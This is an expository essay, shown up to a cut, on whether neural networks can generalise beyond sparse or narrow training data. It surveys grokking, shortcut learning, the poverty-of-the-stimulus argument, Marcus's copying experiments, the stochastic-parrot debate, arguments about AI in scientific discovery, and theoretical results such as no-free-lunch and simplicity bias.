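# Can neural networks generalise beyond sparse and narrow training data?

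## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Chatbots, image generators and translation software all use neural networks. Any set of training examples is finite, so some patterns appear rarely and some kinds of situation never appear. Generalisation is correct performance on cases that were not in the training data. Researchers disagree about how much neural networks can generalise and what that requires.

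An addition table is a version of the problem small enough to inspect. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the sum reached 113, so that 60 + 70 gives 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs, about 3,800 sums with their answers, and held back the rest.

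The network could get those 3,800 sums right by storing each answer or by finding a rule that produces them. Both methods score 100% on the training pairs, so accuracy there can't show which one the network used. On the other pairs, stored answers do no better than chance, about one in 113. In the experiment, accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100% while accuracy on the unseen pairs stayed low. Accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

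For roughly 30% of the unseen pairs, the training data contained the same two numbers in the opposite order (70 + 60 for 60 + 70). Since order doesn't change a sum, a model that only memorised the training sums and ignored order could score about 30% on unseen pairs without any rule for adding, but it could not score near 100%.

Success on one table also doesn't guarantee success on another. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) introduced experiments of this kind and compared them to solving a Sudoku. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, without digits or order, and has to fill in the blanks from the entries around them. The networks managed this for many operations, but for x³ + xy² + y, with remainders taken after division by 97, they only memorised the training entries, even when these covered 95% of the table.

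### How a network learns from examples

A network consists of layers of simple units and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that represents its strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as adjusting these weights when the model makes mistakes.

In the addition case, the network takes the pair 60 and 70 and computes, layer by layer, a probability for each of the 113 possible answers. A formula called the loss then measures how bad this prediction was. A common choice is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct answer. This loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p falls towards 0. The training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and moves each weight slightly that way. It then repeats the process with the next example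 or batch of examples. The loss covers only the training examples, so the network can lower it either by storing the answers or by finding the rule.

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, go through this cycle in stages and on a huge scale. In pre-training, developers run a model over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. When the data is text, the model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model, usually on a small dataset. For example, a developer might fine-tune a general model on radiological images.

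Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores instead of correct answers. The model produces an output, a person or a program rates it, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. In mathematics and coding, a program can often rate the output by checking the answer.

In-context learning is learning from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights. For example, a prompt might contain three English words, each followed by its Welsh translation, and then a fourth English word alone. A capable model continues the pattern by translating the fourth word. Whatever it learned from the examples lasts only as long as they remain in the prompt.

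### Sparse data and narrow data

Training data can be limited in two largely independent ways. Data are sparse when a given pattern, fact or combination appears in them rarely or never. They are narrow when they come from a small range of situations, topics, formats or kinds of signal.

Text from the web is very broad but sparse in languages with few speakers, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that current systems do worse in languages that are less common in their training data. Data can also be plentiful but narrow. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million games of the board game Othello. Each game was only a sequence of moves, with every square represented by one of 60 symbols. The network never received a picture of the board or a statement of the rules.

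The speech in one child's home is both sparse and narrow. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained small language models on transcripts from such homes. To separate the effect of variety from that of amount, they held the total at 100,000 words and drew it from 1, 3, 10 or 18 children. Models trained on more homes were better at predicting new speech pooled from all the homes. The reported slope implies a gain of about 0.36 bits per word from one home to eighteen (a one-bit gain would double the probability the model gives each actual word, on average). Scores on a test of grammar showed no clear trend as the number of homes increased.

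Training can be narrow in several ways. The Othello network's data were narrow in topic. A model that learns only from text may cover every topic and still be narrow in modality, the kind of signal it receives. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described pre-training data to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". Training can also be narrow in objective, which is what the loss or the score rewards. Pre-training rewards only next-token prediction, just as the Othello training rewarded predicting the next move and not winning.

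These are worth keeping apart because an argument about one often doesn't apply to the others. If text leaves out something about the physical world, text on more topics won't necessarily supply it. If the problem is next-token prediction, adding pictures may not help.

Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's training after a broad start. Sutskever compared current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. He contrasted this student with another who practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and goes on to have the better career. He suspected that developers, without quite meaning to, take their training tasks from the tests on which they want good results. The comparison is only an analogy and the claim about developers is a guess, but they explain how a model could do very well on tests and disappoint at work.

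### Memorised answers, surface statistics and learned structure

A network memorises when it stores particular training examples, so that its performance depends on having seen them. This is not a defect in itself, since some facts, such as the capitals of countries, follow no rule and have to be memorised. It becomes a problem when people mistake memorised answers for evidence that the network has learned a rule.

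Surface statistics are regularities in which symbols occur together, as opposed to the process that produced them. Learning them takes more than storing examples but less than learning a rule. The simplest way to use them is a table of counts. Feng and Frank built one that predicts each word from up to four words before it, and used it as a check on their neural networks. Across 240 pairings of one child's training data with another child's speech, the table's scores correlated with the networks' scores at 0.91. Word counts are therefore enough to explain much of what looked like neural networks adapting to particular households.

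Learned structure is an internal representation or procedure that corresponds to the rule or process behind the data and that the network uses to produce its output. For a network that predicts Othello moves, learned structure would be an internal record of which squares hold black discs and which hold white, whereas surface statistics would be facts about which moves tend to follow which. If researchers can read such a record out of the network but changing it does not change the predicted moves, it does not count as learned structure, because the network does not appear to use it.

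A network may also learn a shortcut, which is a rule that fits the training data but differs from the intended rule on other cases. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned their positions. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's rate of pneumonia to make its predictions.

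At least three rules fit the star and moon pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Which rule a network learns depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the same data equally well. Here the bias came from the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position in a picture, could not have used position as a shortcut.

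All such tests assume that the researchers kept the test cases out of the training data. Contamination occurs when the training data includes test questions or their answers. Anyone can list the training pairs from an addition table, but it is far harder to check trillions of words from the web. A model that reproduces a leaked answer also looks just like one that worked it out. The *International AI Safety Report* lists contamination as one reason common tests are poor guides to performance in real use.

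### How new is a new case?

The training distribution is the process, with its probabilities, that produces the training examples. The mildest kind of novelty is a new draw from that same process. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) recount in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that for decades researchers on language processing tested little else. They split their data at random, trained on one part and tested on the other. Scores on GLUE, a popular set of language tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to over 90 within a year. Meanwhile, other studies found that models with top scores did poorly when the genre changed, the sentences grew longer or the task took a slightly different form. A random split cannot reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut works equally well in both parts. The unseen entries of the addition table are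 also new draws from the training distribution, so the striking result on them concerns the mildest kind of novelty.

A harder test uses new combinations of known parts, and success on it is called compositional generalisation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) builds such tests from operations on strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along the alphabet, so that APPL becomes NCCY. Another moves the first letter to the end, which turns NCCY into CCYN. A model might be trained on each operation separately and then be tested on both in sequence. The paper also includes an intermediate level, in which training covers only some of the parts of the new combination.

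The cases furthest from the training data are those that the training process could never have produced. If the process draws only sums of at most 16 digits, a sum of 100 digits has probability zero however long training goes on, even though the rule for adding is the same.

Researchers call a test case out-of-distribution when it comes from a different process than the training examples. The term covers both a new combination of two familiar letter-manipulation tasks and a sum six times as long as any in training, so readers learn little from a report of "out-of-distribution failure" alone.

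### Three claims that people run together

People who doubt that neural networks generalise may mean that a network cannot go beyond its data at all, that it can but needs far more data than people do, or that it can but does so unreliably. These claims call for different evidence.

One good counterexample refutes a claim that something never happens, so the addition table is enough to refute the crudest version of the ceiling. Its defenders can still argue that it holds for harder kinds of novelty. In *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, Wei (2026) writes that the success of current networks "exists only within the training distribution", citing models that learn to add 16-digit numbers but collapse at 32 digits. Yet Wei's own neural network, after training on 16 digits, added million-digit numbers without error. It applies one small local rule at every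 digit position, repeatedly, until the result settles. If there is a ceiling here, it belongs to particular designs and ways of training, not to neural networks in general.

Wei also holds that if a rule has no exceptions, any accuracy below 100% proves that a model has not learned the rule at all. That seems too strict, because people who know how to add still make mistakes in long sums. By this standard, every such mistake would be proof of a limit on ability.

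*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) puts a child's input by age three at 30 to 40 million words at most, while developers routinely train language models on trillions. Frank also compared the vocabulary records of 1,841 children with small language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children. Children learned more from each further stretch of experience than from the one before, while the models' proportional returns stayed constant. The measures are not quite alike, since the children's scores are parents' reports of which words a child says and the models' scores reflect how well they predict a word. Frank notes that in-context learning, which might seem similar to a child's quick uptake of a new word, typically emerges only after vastly more data than any child receives.

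Measuring reliability takes repeated testing. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. A year earlier, Sutskever had described a similar problem to Patel, in which a coding model introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He concluded that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Patel divided this claim into two questions: why models need so much more data than people, and why, data aside, they are so much harder to teach.

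One experiment can be evidence both that networks have no ceiling and that they need a lot of data. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) tested language models on grammatical patterns used in the long-running argument in linguistics that what children hear is too limited to explain what they come to know. After about 10 million words, with no direct examples of the patterns, the models had learned a fair amount about them, which would be impossible if there were a ceiling. But on binding, the part of grammar that determines whom "himself" can refer to, they levelled off at about 75% even with 100 million words, whereas children reach 90% by the age of six.

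## Arguments that training data set a ceiling

### Chomsky's poverty of the stimulus

The argument about children and grammar comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who called it the poverty of the stimulus. A standard example is the yes-or-no question. To turn "The man is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front. A child who hears only short questions could conclude that the rule is to move the first "is" in the sentence or to move the "is" of the main clause. The two rules give different results only when a sentence contains more than one "is". From "The man who is tall is happy", the main-clause rule produces "Is the man who is tall happy?", while the first-"is" rule produces "Is the man who tall is happy?", which no English speaker says.

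Chomsky held that children rarely or never hear the longer questions that would distinguish these rules. They still settle on the main-clause rule. Since what they hear fits both rules, something besides the input must determine which one they learn. Chomsky concluded that children are born with constraints on what a grammar can be.

Much of this argument applies to any learner, because finite data always fit more than one rule. A network therefore also needs an inductive bias. The argument sets a ceiling for networks only if general-purpose networks lack the bias children are born with. In that case, a network trained only on what a child hears would often learn the wrong rule, and more sentences of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would fit the wrong rule too.

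Empiricists, who think people learn language mainly from experience, agree that learners need some bias. They doubt that this bias has to be specific to language, and they hold that the input contains some relevant evidence. To learn a pattern, a learner may use examples of related patterns (indirect evidence) as well as examples of the pattern itself (direct evidence).

*Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (Elman, 1998) showed how a network can generalise from indirect evidence. Elman invented a language with 1,030 possible sentences and trained a network to predict each next word in a sample of 1,000 sentences, with repeats, in which "boy" was never the object of a verb. Early in training, the network gave "boy" a low probability after "the girl talks to". After 10,000 training steps, it predicted "boy" there as an acceptable object. In this language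 only people eat or give things, and "boy" had appeared as the subject of such verbs, so the network had come to represent "boy" much like "girl" and "Sue", which did appear as objects.

Elman's networks failed to generalise when they had too few examples. They were also less likely to generalise when "boy" was common in every position except one, so the word's absence from that position served as evidence that it did not belong there. This matters for Chomsky's argument because children get little explicit correction and would need some other way to learn what not to say.

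Elman's result undermines the inference that a learner can't learn a construction it has never heard. But Chomsky could still be right about English, because working out that "boy" behaves like "girl" is much easier than choosing between rules for questions. Whether he is right depends on how much indirect evidence real speech contains, which researchers can investigate by training networks on as much language as a child hears. A chatbot that forms long questions correctly doesn't settle the matter, since its training text contains many of them.

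### Marcus's even numbers

The psychologist Gary Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, described a failure to generalise that more data of the same kind cannot fix. He treated each input as a list of features and defined the training space as the set of all inputs whose feature values all appeared in training. A new combination of familiar values is therefore inside the space, but even one unfamiliar value puts an input outside it.

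Marcus's example was copying binary numbers, which are written in 0s and 1s and end in 0 if even and 1 if odd. He built a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and ten hidden units between them. It copied all 1,024 ten-digit inputs correctly when it was trained on all of them. When it was trained only on the even numbers, it copied odd numbers with the last digit changed to 0. The result was the same whatever the number of hidden units or layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples. People who see similar examples consistently copy the final 1.

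The network's answer is reasonable, since "copy the first nine digits and end with 0" fits the training data exactly as well as "copy every digit". The network fails because its bias differs from ours.

A smaller network shows where this bias comes from. Suppose five inputs connect directly to five outputs, and each output is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. After each example, training changes every weight by this amount:

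change in weight = learning rate × (target output − actual output) × input

The last input is 0 for every even number, so training on even numbers leaves the weights from that input at their random starting values. When the network is given an odd number, the last input is 1 for the first time, and those random weights affect the result.

Hidden layers don't help, because a similar problem arises at the output. The weights leading directly into the last output change only in response to that output's own error, and its target was 0 in every training example. Training therefore pushes it towards 0, even if the other outputs have learned to copy their inputs. Marcus called this training independence. For the same reason, a network that has learned "a rose is a rose" for 999 words will not extend the pattern to the thousandth if each word has its own input and output.

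Elman thought this kind of failure was harmless and common in animals. Cats that grow up without seeing horizontal stripes do not develop the brain cells that respond to them, and adult Japanese speakers have trouble telling r from l. Infants in an experiment may seem to generalise to something new when they have met its features many times elsewhere.

An experiment in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of Marcus's 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, weakens this reply. Marcus gave a network an extra input that switched it between copying a four-digit binary number and inverting it, which turns 1110 into 0001. He trained it to invert all 16 numbers, so that every input took both values, and then to copy only the even ones. The network still could not copy 1111. *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks* (2018) found that inactive inputs impede learning, but also that avoiding them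 is not enough. A standard network has no built-in bias towards comparing corresponding inputs.

### Designs that can copy

Sharing weights between positions removes the failure. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, compared a five-digit network like the one above with a convolutional network, which shares its weights in this way and so applies what it learns from the first four digits to the fifth. Both networks copied every even number. On odd numbers, the standard network averaged 12% correct over 100 runs, and the convolutional network averaged 100%. The standard network sometimes succeeded because its untrained weights occasionally started at values that happened to work.

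The standard network can compute every function that the convolutional network can. The convolutional network generalised better because its design excluded most of the other rules that fit the even numbers.

Less principled changes also work. In *Extrapolation in NLP*, Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) succeeded by giving the network a 0 for every 1 in the binary number and a 1 for every 0. The last input is then always 1 during training, so its weights do change. The even number 30, or 11110, becomes 00001, which is an example of copying the last position by itself. Mitchell and colleagues called this a "cheap hack", because it would fail if more than one digit were fixed. They also tried converting the five digits into a single number, so that the network only had to learn to multiply by one. That works for numbers of any size, though it avoids the original difficulty.

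Transformers, the design behind current language models, also share weights across positions. Their central mechanism, attention, lets each position draw on information from other positions, depending on how well their contents match. A transformer can use attention to copy a word from anywhere earlier in a sentence, so it can complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket" even if it has never seen that sentence. It still needs trained weights for the word itself, but language models usually split rare words into pieces that are common in their training text. An unfamiliar word is then a new combination of familiar parts, which is inside the training space.

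Marcus accepted that a network could copy. He discussed one that moves a single copying unit along the digits, and he regarded it as an implementation of a symbolic program that copies each digit in turn. He was arguing against a theory that the human mind works without rules that apply to any value of a variable. Whether a convolutional network implements such a rule matters for that theory, but not for what networks can learn.

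His argument still shows that success can depend on someone choosing a suitable design. Mitchell and colleagues recount a reply by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who said that no method really extrapolates, and that apparent extrapolation is interpolation within a representation that makes the old and new cases look alike. They countered with the example of Edmond Halley, who used Newton's law of gravity in 1705 to predict the return of a comet with an orbital period twice as long as any Newton knew. Newton's law applied to all celestial bodies, whereas earlier models needed separate settings for each one. The disagreement is partly about words, since Newton's law is the sort of representation Dietterich had in mind. The practical question is whether a network can find such a representation for itself.

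### Fodor and Pylyshyn on systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn raised a related problem in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They called human thought systematic because someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A system that builds thoughts out of symbols is automatically systematic, because the two thoughts use the same parts and the same way of combining them. Researchers may train a network to handle both sentences, but they could just as well train it to handle only one. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks don't explain why human thought is systematic, unless they merely implement a symbol system.

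This argument is about guarantees, and a network without one may still learn to behave systematically. If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. Mitchell and colleagues tested how consistently a model trained to judge the relation between two sentences followed this rule, by giving it contradictory pairs in both orders. It recognised 85.9% of them in the original order and 78.1% in reverse. They then changed the design so that the decision about contradiction combined both orders equally. This version recognised 85.7% and 85.2%, and its accuracy on the whole test fell by less than one percentage point.

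The original model had therefore learned most, but not all, of the symmetry without anyone building it in. That is less than Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute to people, but much more than a ceiling set by the training data would allow. The repair also worked only because the researchers knew which symmetry to impose, and nobody has a full list of the symmetries in English.

### The octopus and the parrot

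In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued more broadly that a model has no way to learn meaning from text alone. They defined form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language. A model trained only on text receives the form without the speaker's intentions, so it cannot learn how the two are related.

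They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and begins answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks.

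Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the idea its popular name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper mostly about the costs and harms of large language models. A stochastic parrot is a system that joins pieces of language according to how probable each combination is, without reference to meaning.

The usual reply is that text carries traces of the events that produced it. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, part of the online companion to a book on the dangers of AI, gives the example of a medical report. The report describes a patient with confusion and tremors, then continues, "Serum ammonia levels were found to be", where the next word might be "elevated" or "normal". The doctor only had to write down the measurement, but a model has to predict it from the symptoms. A model trained on many such reports reaches the lowest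 loss if it captures something about how the body works.

This shows that text contains information about the world and that training rewards a model for using it. A given model may not use this information, however, because using surface statistics also lowers the loss. If Anyone Builds It points out that simple word-count programs write far less convincing prose than language models do. Language models therefore do more than such programs, but the comparison doesn't show how much more.

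The octopus also has unusually narrow data. It has only heard two people chat, while a model trained on the web has read about people fighting off bears with sticks. If a chatbot gives A sound advice, that is weak evidence that it can generalise, since it may be repeating what it read. A fair version of the test would use a danger nobody has written about.

Part of Bender and Koller's argument would hold even then. If meaning requires a connection to things outside language, a model trained only on text lacks meaning by definition, however good its advice. But this conclusion no longer limits what the model can do. Bender and Koller also accepted that other data could supply the connection, so their argument does not cover networks that learn from images or from the results of their own actions.

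### Whether imitators can discover anything

In 2026 the debate turned to scientific discovery. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks that discovery requires a system to produce variations, evaluate them and keep the good ones. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his argument that an ordinary generative model only produces variations. It learns to produce outputs that resemble its examples, so when an output is good, that is usually because the examples were good. The model can't evaluate new outputs, so it may produce a valuable idea and fail to keep it.

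Sutton limits this argument to models that don't evaluate their output as they run. He accepts that systems with an added test of success can make real discoveries. His examples include the Go program AlphaGo, the theorem prover AlphaProof and the programming agent Claude Code. Many deployed systems already combine a language model with reward training, search or automatic checking, so the simple form of the argument doesn't apply to them.

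The argument applies better where checking is hard. In an earlier interview, *Richard Sutton*, Patel said that models trained with rewards had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asked Sutton why the method wouldn't extend to other fields. Sutton answered that mathematics is mostly computation, whereas a system has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world from experience. He also said that language models predict what a person would say, not what will happen. In the medical report the two overlap, because predicting the doctor's next word means predicting the result of a blood test. But the model doesn't order the test, and it can't try a treatment to see what happens.

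In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models without extended reasoning produced a narrow range of similar ideas, while reasoning models ranged more widely. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, the hypothesis that an effect doesn't exist, though people do so more freely. Automatic evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists. However, a model trained on the scientists' ratings beat the best existing evaluators by up to 27% and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. Models can therefore learn some scientific judgement from people, although a judgement that agrees with reviewers may still be wrong.

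In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) argues that induction, which finds rules in data, could not have produced general relativity. Experiments had confirmed the equality of gravitational and inertial mass, on which Newton's account of falling bodies relies, to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learned by reducing its prediction errors would therefore have had almost nothing to correct. Deduction, which derives consequences from premises, could not have supplied the theory's premises either. Zahavy distinguishes both from abduction, which invents an explanation for something surprising.

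The remaining kind of reasoning is abduction. Einstein used it when he imagined that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Zahavy thinks this step drew on bodily experience, which a model trained on text lacks.

Zahavy concedes that a current language model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions. He also concedes that it might identify the conflict between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light in the equations of electromagnetism. The conflict weakens his claim that there was nothing to correct, because a contradiction between two successful theories is a kind of error signal, even when each predicts its own observations well. His example also shows that a great discovery needed hardly any new data. It drew on the experience of falling, which people have often described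 in writing. He may be right that descriptions aren't enough, but he gives no experiment to show it. His remedy is to train networks in simulated worlds where they can act, so the ceiling he describes comes from narrow data rather than from neural networks themselves.

The sociologist Harry Collins argues in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that the limit is social. He says computers do well when scientists already agree on what the objects and data are, as in chess or protein folding. He points to BACON, an early program said to have rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found the pattern in data that people had already cleaned up to fit those laws, while Kepler had to establish what counted as data. Communities of scientists settle such questions together and invent language for them. In Collins's view, a language model imitates the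 language of these communities without belonging to them.

This argument is less about training data than the others are. A model that works with a laboratory, reads the laboratory's results and proposes terms that the laboratory's members adopt would at least partly participate in the way Collins requires. He might answer that the members were still making the decisions. Evans's survey gives him some support, since the models did worst in fields with competing perspectives and changing theories, where interpretation depends on context.

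Others reject the assumption that a model trained to imitate people cannot surpass them. In a 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that predicting people well requires understanding what produces their behaviour. A good enough model might then work out what someone with far greater insight would do, even if no such person exists. He expected this to work to a fair degree, but not without limit. His argument assumes that models can extrapolate, and two years later he was stressing how badly they generalise.

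François Fleuret, a machine-learning researcher, has made the simpler point that the people whom models imitate had new ideas. A perfect imitation of a scientist would therefore have new ideas too. But published text mostly records the ideas that worked, with much less about how people reached them, so the examples a model would need to learn from are sparse.

### What would count against each argument

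Chomsky's argument would be weaker if a network with no built-in grammar matched children on a pattern after learning from a child's input with every direct example of that pattern removed. Partial success would only show that indirect evidence helps, which most of his defenders can accept.

Marcus's claim about standard networks follows from the formula for changing their weights, so we shouldn't expect an experiment to overturn it. The claim has already failed for networks in general. A more interesting version is that designers must always supply the right symmetry. A network would count against this version if it discovered a symmetry from its training data and then applied it to symbols it had never seen in that role. The telling evidence against Fodor and Pylyshyn would be a network design that reliably learned to handle both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" from many different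 sets of training data, without containing anything that amounts to a symbol system.

Bender and Koller's prediction that the octopus in their thought experiment will fail can be tested, although no behaviour could refute their definition of meaning. To refute the prediction, a model trained only on text would have to correctly answer questions about physical situations that no text describes. Evidence that the model kept an internal record of the situation and used it to answer would strengthen the case against the prediction.

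Sutton would be wrong if a model trained only to imitate could reliably tell which of its own new ideas are good, without reward training, an external checker or a person choosing among its outputs. A proof found by a system with a proof checker isn't a counterexample, since he already allows for that case.

Zahavy's argument could be tested by training a model only on text written up to 1906. If the model proposed the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, and no later text had leaked into its training data, that would seriously weaken his argument. For Collins, the evidence would have to be that scientists had adopted a concept introduced by a model and used it to decide what to measure next.

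## What mathematical results allow and rule out

### No free lunch

Chomsky and Marcus both relied on the fact that finite data always fit more than one rule. David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem, proved in 1996, makes generalising from such data look much harder. As Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), every learner's accuracy on unseen cases is 50% when averaged over every possible way of labelling the inputs 0 or 1.

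A case with inputs of three binary digits is small enough to check by hand. There are eight inputs, from 000 to 111, and 256 ways of labelling them. Suppose a learner receives the labels of every input except 011 and 110, and each of the six labels matches the input's first digit. Most people would then predict 0 for 011 and 1 for 110. But four of the 256 labellings fit the six examples, one for each way of filling the two gaps:

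| True label of 011 | True label of 110 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 of 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 of 2 |

The learner averages one correct prediction out of two, as would any other learner, including one that made the opposite predictions. Knowing the seventh label wouldn't help predict the eighth.

The theorem assumes that all 256 labellings are equally likely, as if each label were decided by a coin toss. Earlier tosses carry no information about later ones, so no learner could do better than chance. The theorem therefore rules out a learner that generalises whatever the world is like, but a learner may still generalise in a world with regularities. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2022) adds that the theorem assumes learners work from data alone. Many standard methods also need a model, which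 supplies a bias, and they can be justified relative to that model.

### Simple rules and compressible data

Goldblum and colleagues reply that real data are far more regular than coin tosses. They measure regularity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A very short program can produce a million zeros, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, and at most one in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Yet Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of standard image datasets and many tabular datasets to well below their original length.

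They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into pictures and gave the pictures to convolutional networks designed for photographs. The networks predicted the labels well, although the position of a number in such a picture means nothing. The networks' bias was therefore useful even for data very unlike photographs.

Part of this bias exists before training. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. It has 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They set the weights at random up to ten billion times and recorded which function each setting produced. If all functions were equally likely, they would almost certainly never have drawn the same one twice. Instead,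 some functions came up many times, and these were simple. Many settings of the weights produce the same simple function, so a search through the weights is more likely to end at one.

This finding left open whether networks generalise because they favour simple functions, or whether the two merely occur together. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by weakening the bias towards simplicity. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance. Ordinary networks did much better when the target function was simple. Drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakens the bias, and networks trained this way made many more errors on simple targets. Both kinds of network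 did badly on very complex targets.

The bias towards simple functions has to be very strong. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of available functions, so the probability of each one has to halve to compensate. In the networks with a weakened bias, Mingard and colleagues estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, but this was too little to offset the greater number of complex functions. Widening the range of starting weights could affect training in other ways, but it also reduced accuracy on photographs and handwritten digits, as their account predicts. They don't claim that simplicity explains why one good network performs better than another.

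Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that neural networks are not the only models that can fit noise and still generalise from structured data. Suppose we fit a curve to points using a formula with powers of x up to x¹⁵, and add a penalty that grows with the power. If the points lie on a line, the result is a line. If they don't, the formula uses higher powers as needed, and with enough powers it can fit even pure noise. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias because it disfavours complicated rules without excluding them. It explains how a network that can memorise random labels can still find the pattern in real ones.

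There is also a guarantee. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a standard version for a rule that fits every training example. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ (L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

where L is the length of the rule's description in bits and n is the number of training examples. A rule that takes 1,000 bits to describe and fits 100,000 examples has an error of at most 0.7%, with 99% confidence. The reasoning is that a bad rule is unlikely to survive many tests. A rule that is wrong 1% of the time has about one chance in 23,000 of getting 1,000 examples right. Since there are only so many short rules, it is unlikely that any bad one among them fits all the data by luck.

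Researchers can check part of this for a real network by compressing it and measuring the file size. Wilson cites such a calculation for a network with millions of weights that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The calculation allows for training errors and guarantees, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 16.6%. Larger networks often compress to smaller files after training, so having more weights doesn't by itself weaken the guarantee.

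However, the guarantee also requires the new cases to be independent draws from the training distribution. Nobody can establish this by examining the network, and tests that use longer sums than any in training violate the requirement by design.

### Where the loss is silent

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, show how much can happen where such guarantees don't apply. They trained a transformer on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. These strings obey two rules: the number of a's equals the number of b's, and no a comes after a b.

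The prompt "abaa" already breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero in training. The model can still obey the first rule by adding two b's, but whatever it adds, its loss on the training distribution stays the same, even when measured on unlimited new strings. Statisticians call a property like this non-identifiable, meaning that no amount of such data can determine it.

The trained model balanced the letters after 43.7% of such prompts, on average over 20 training runs. An untrained network scored zero, but it can't complete ordinary prompts either. A more informative comparison is with two other models that the researchers trained further, one to encourage balancing on these prompts and one to discourage it. All three trained models reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they balanced the letters.

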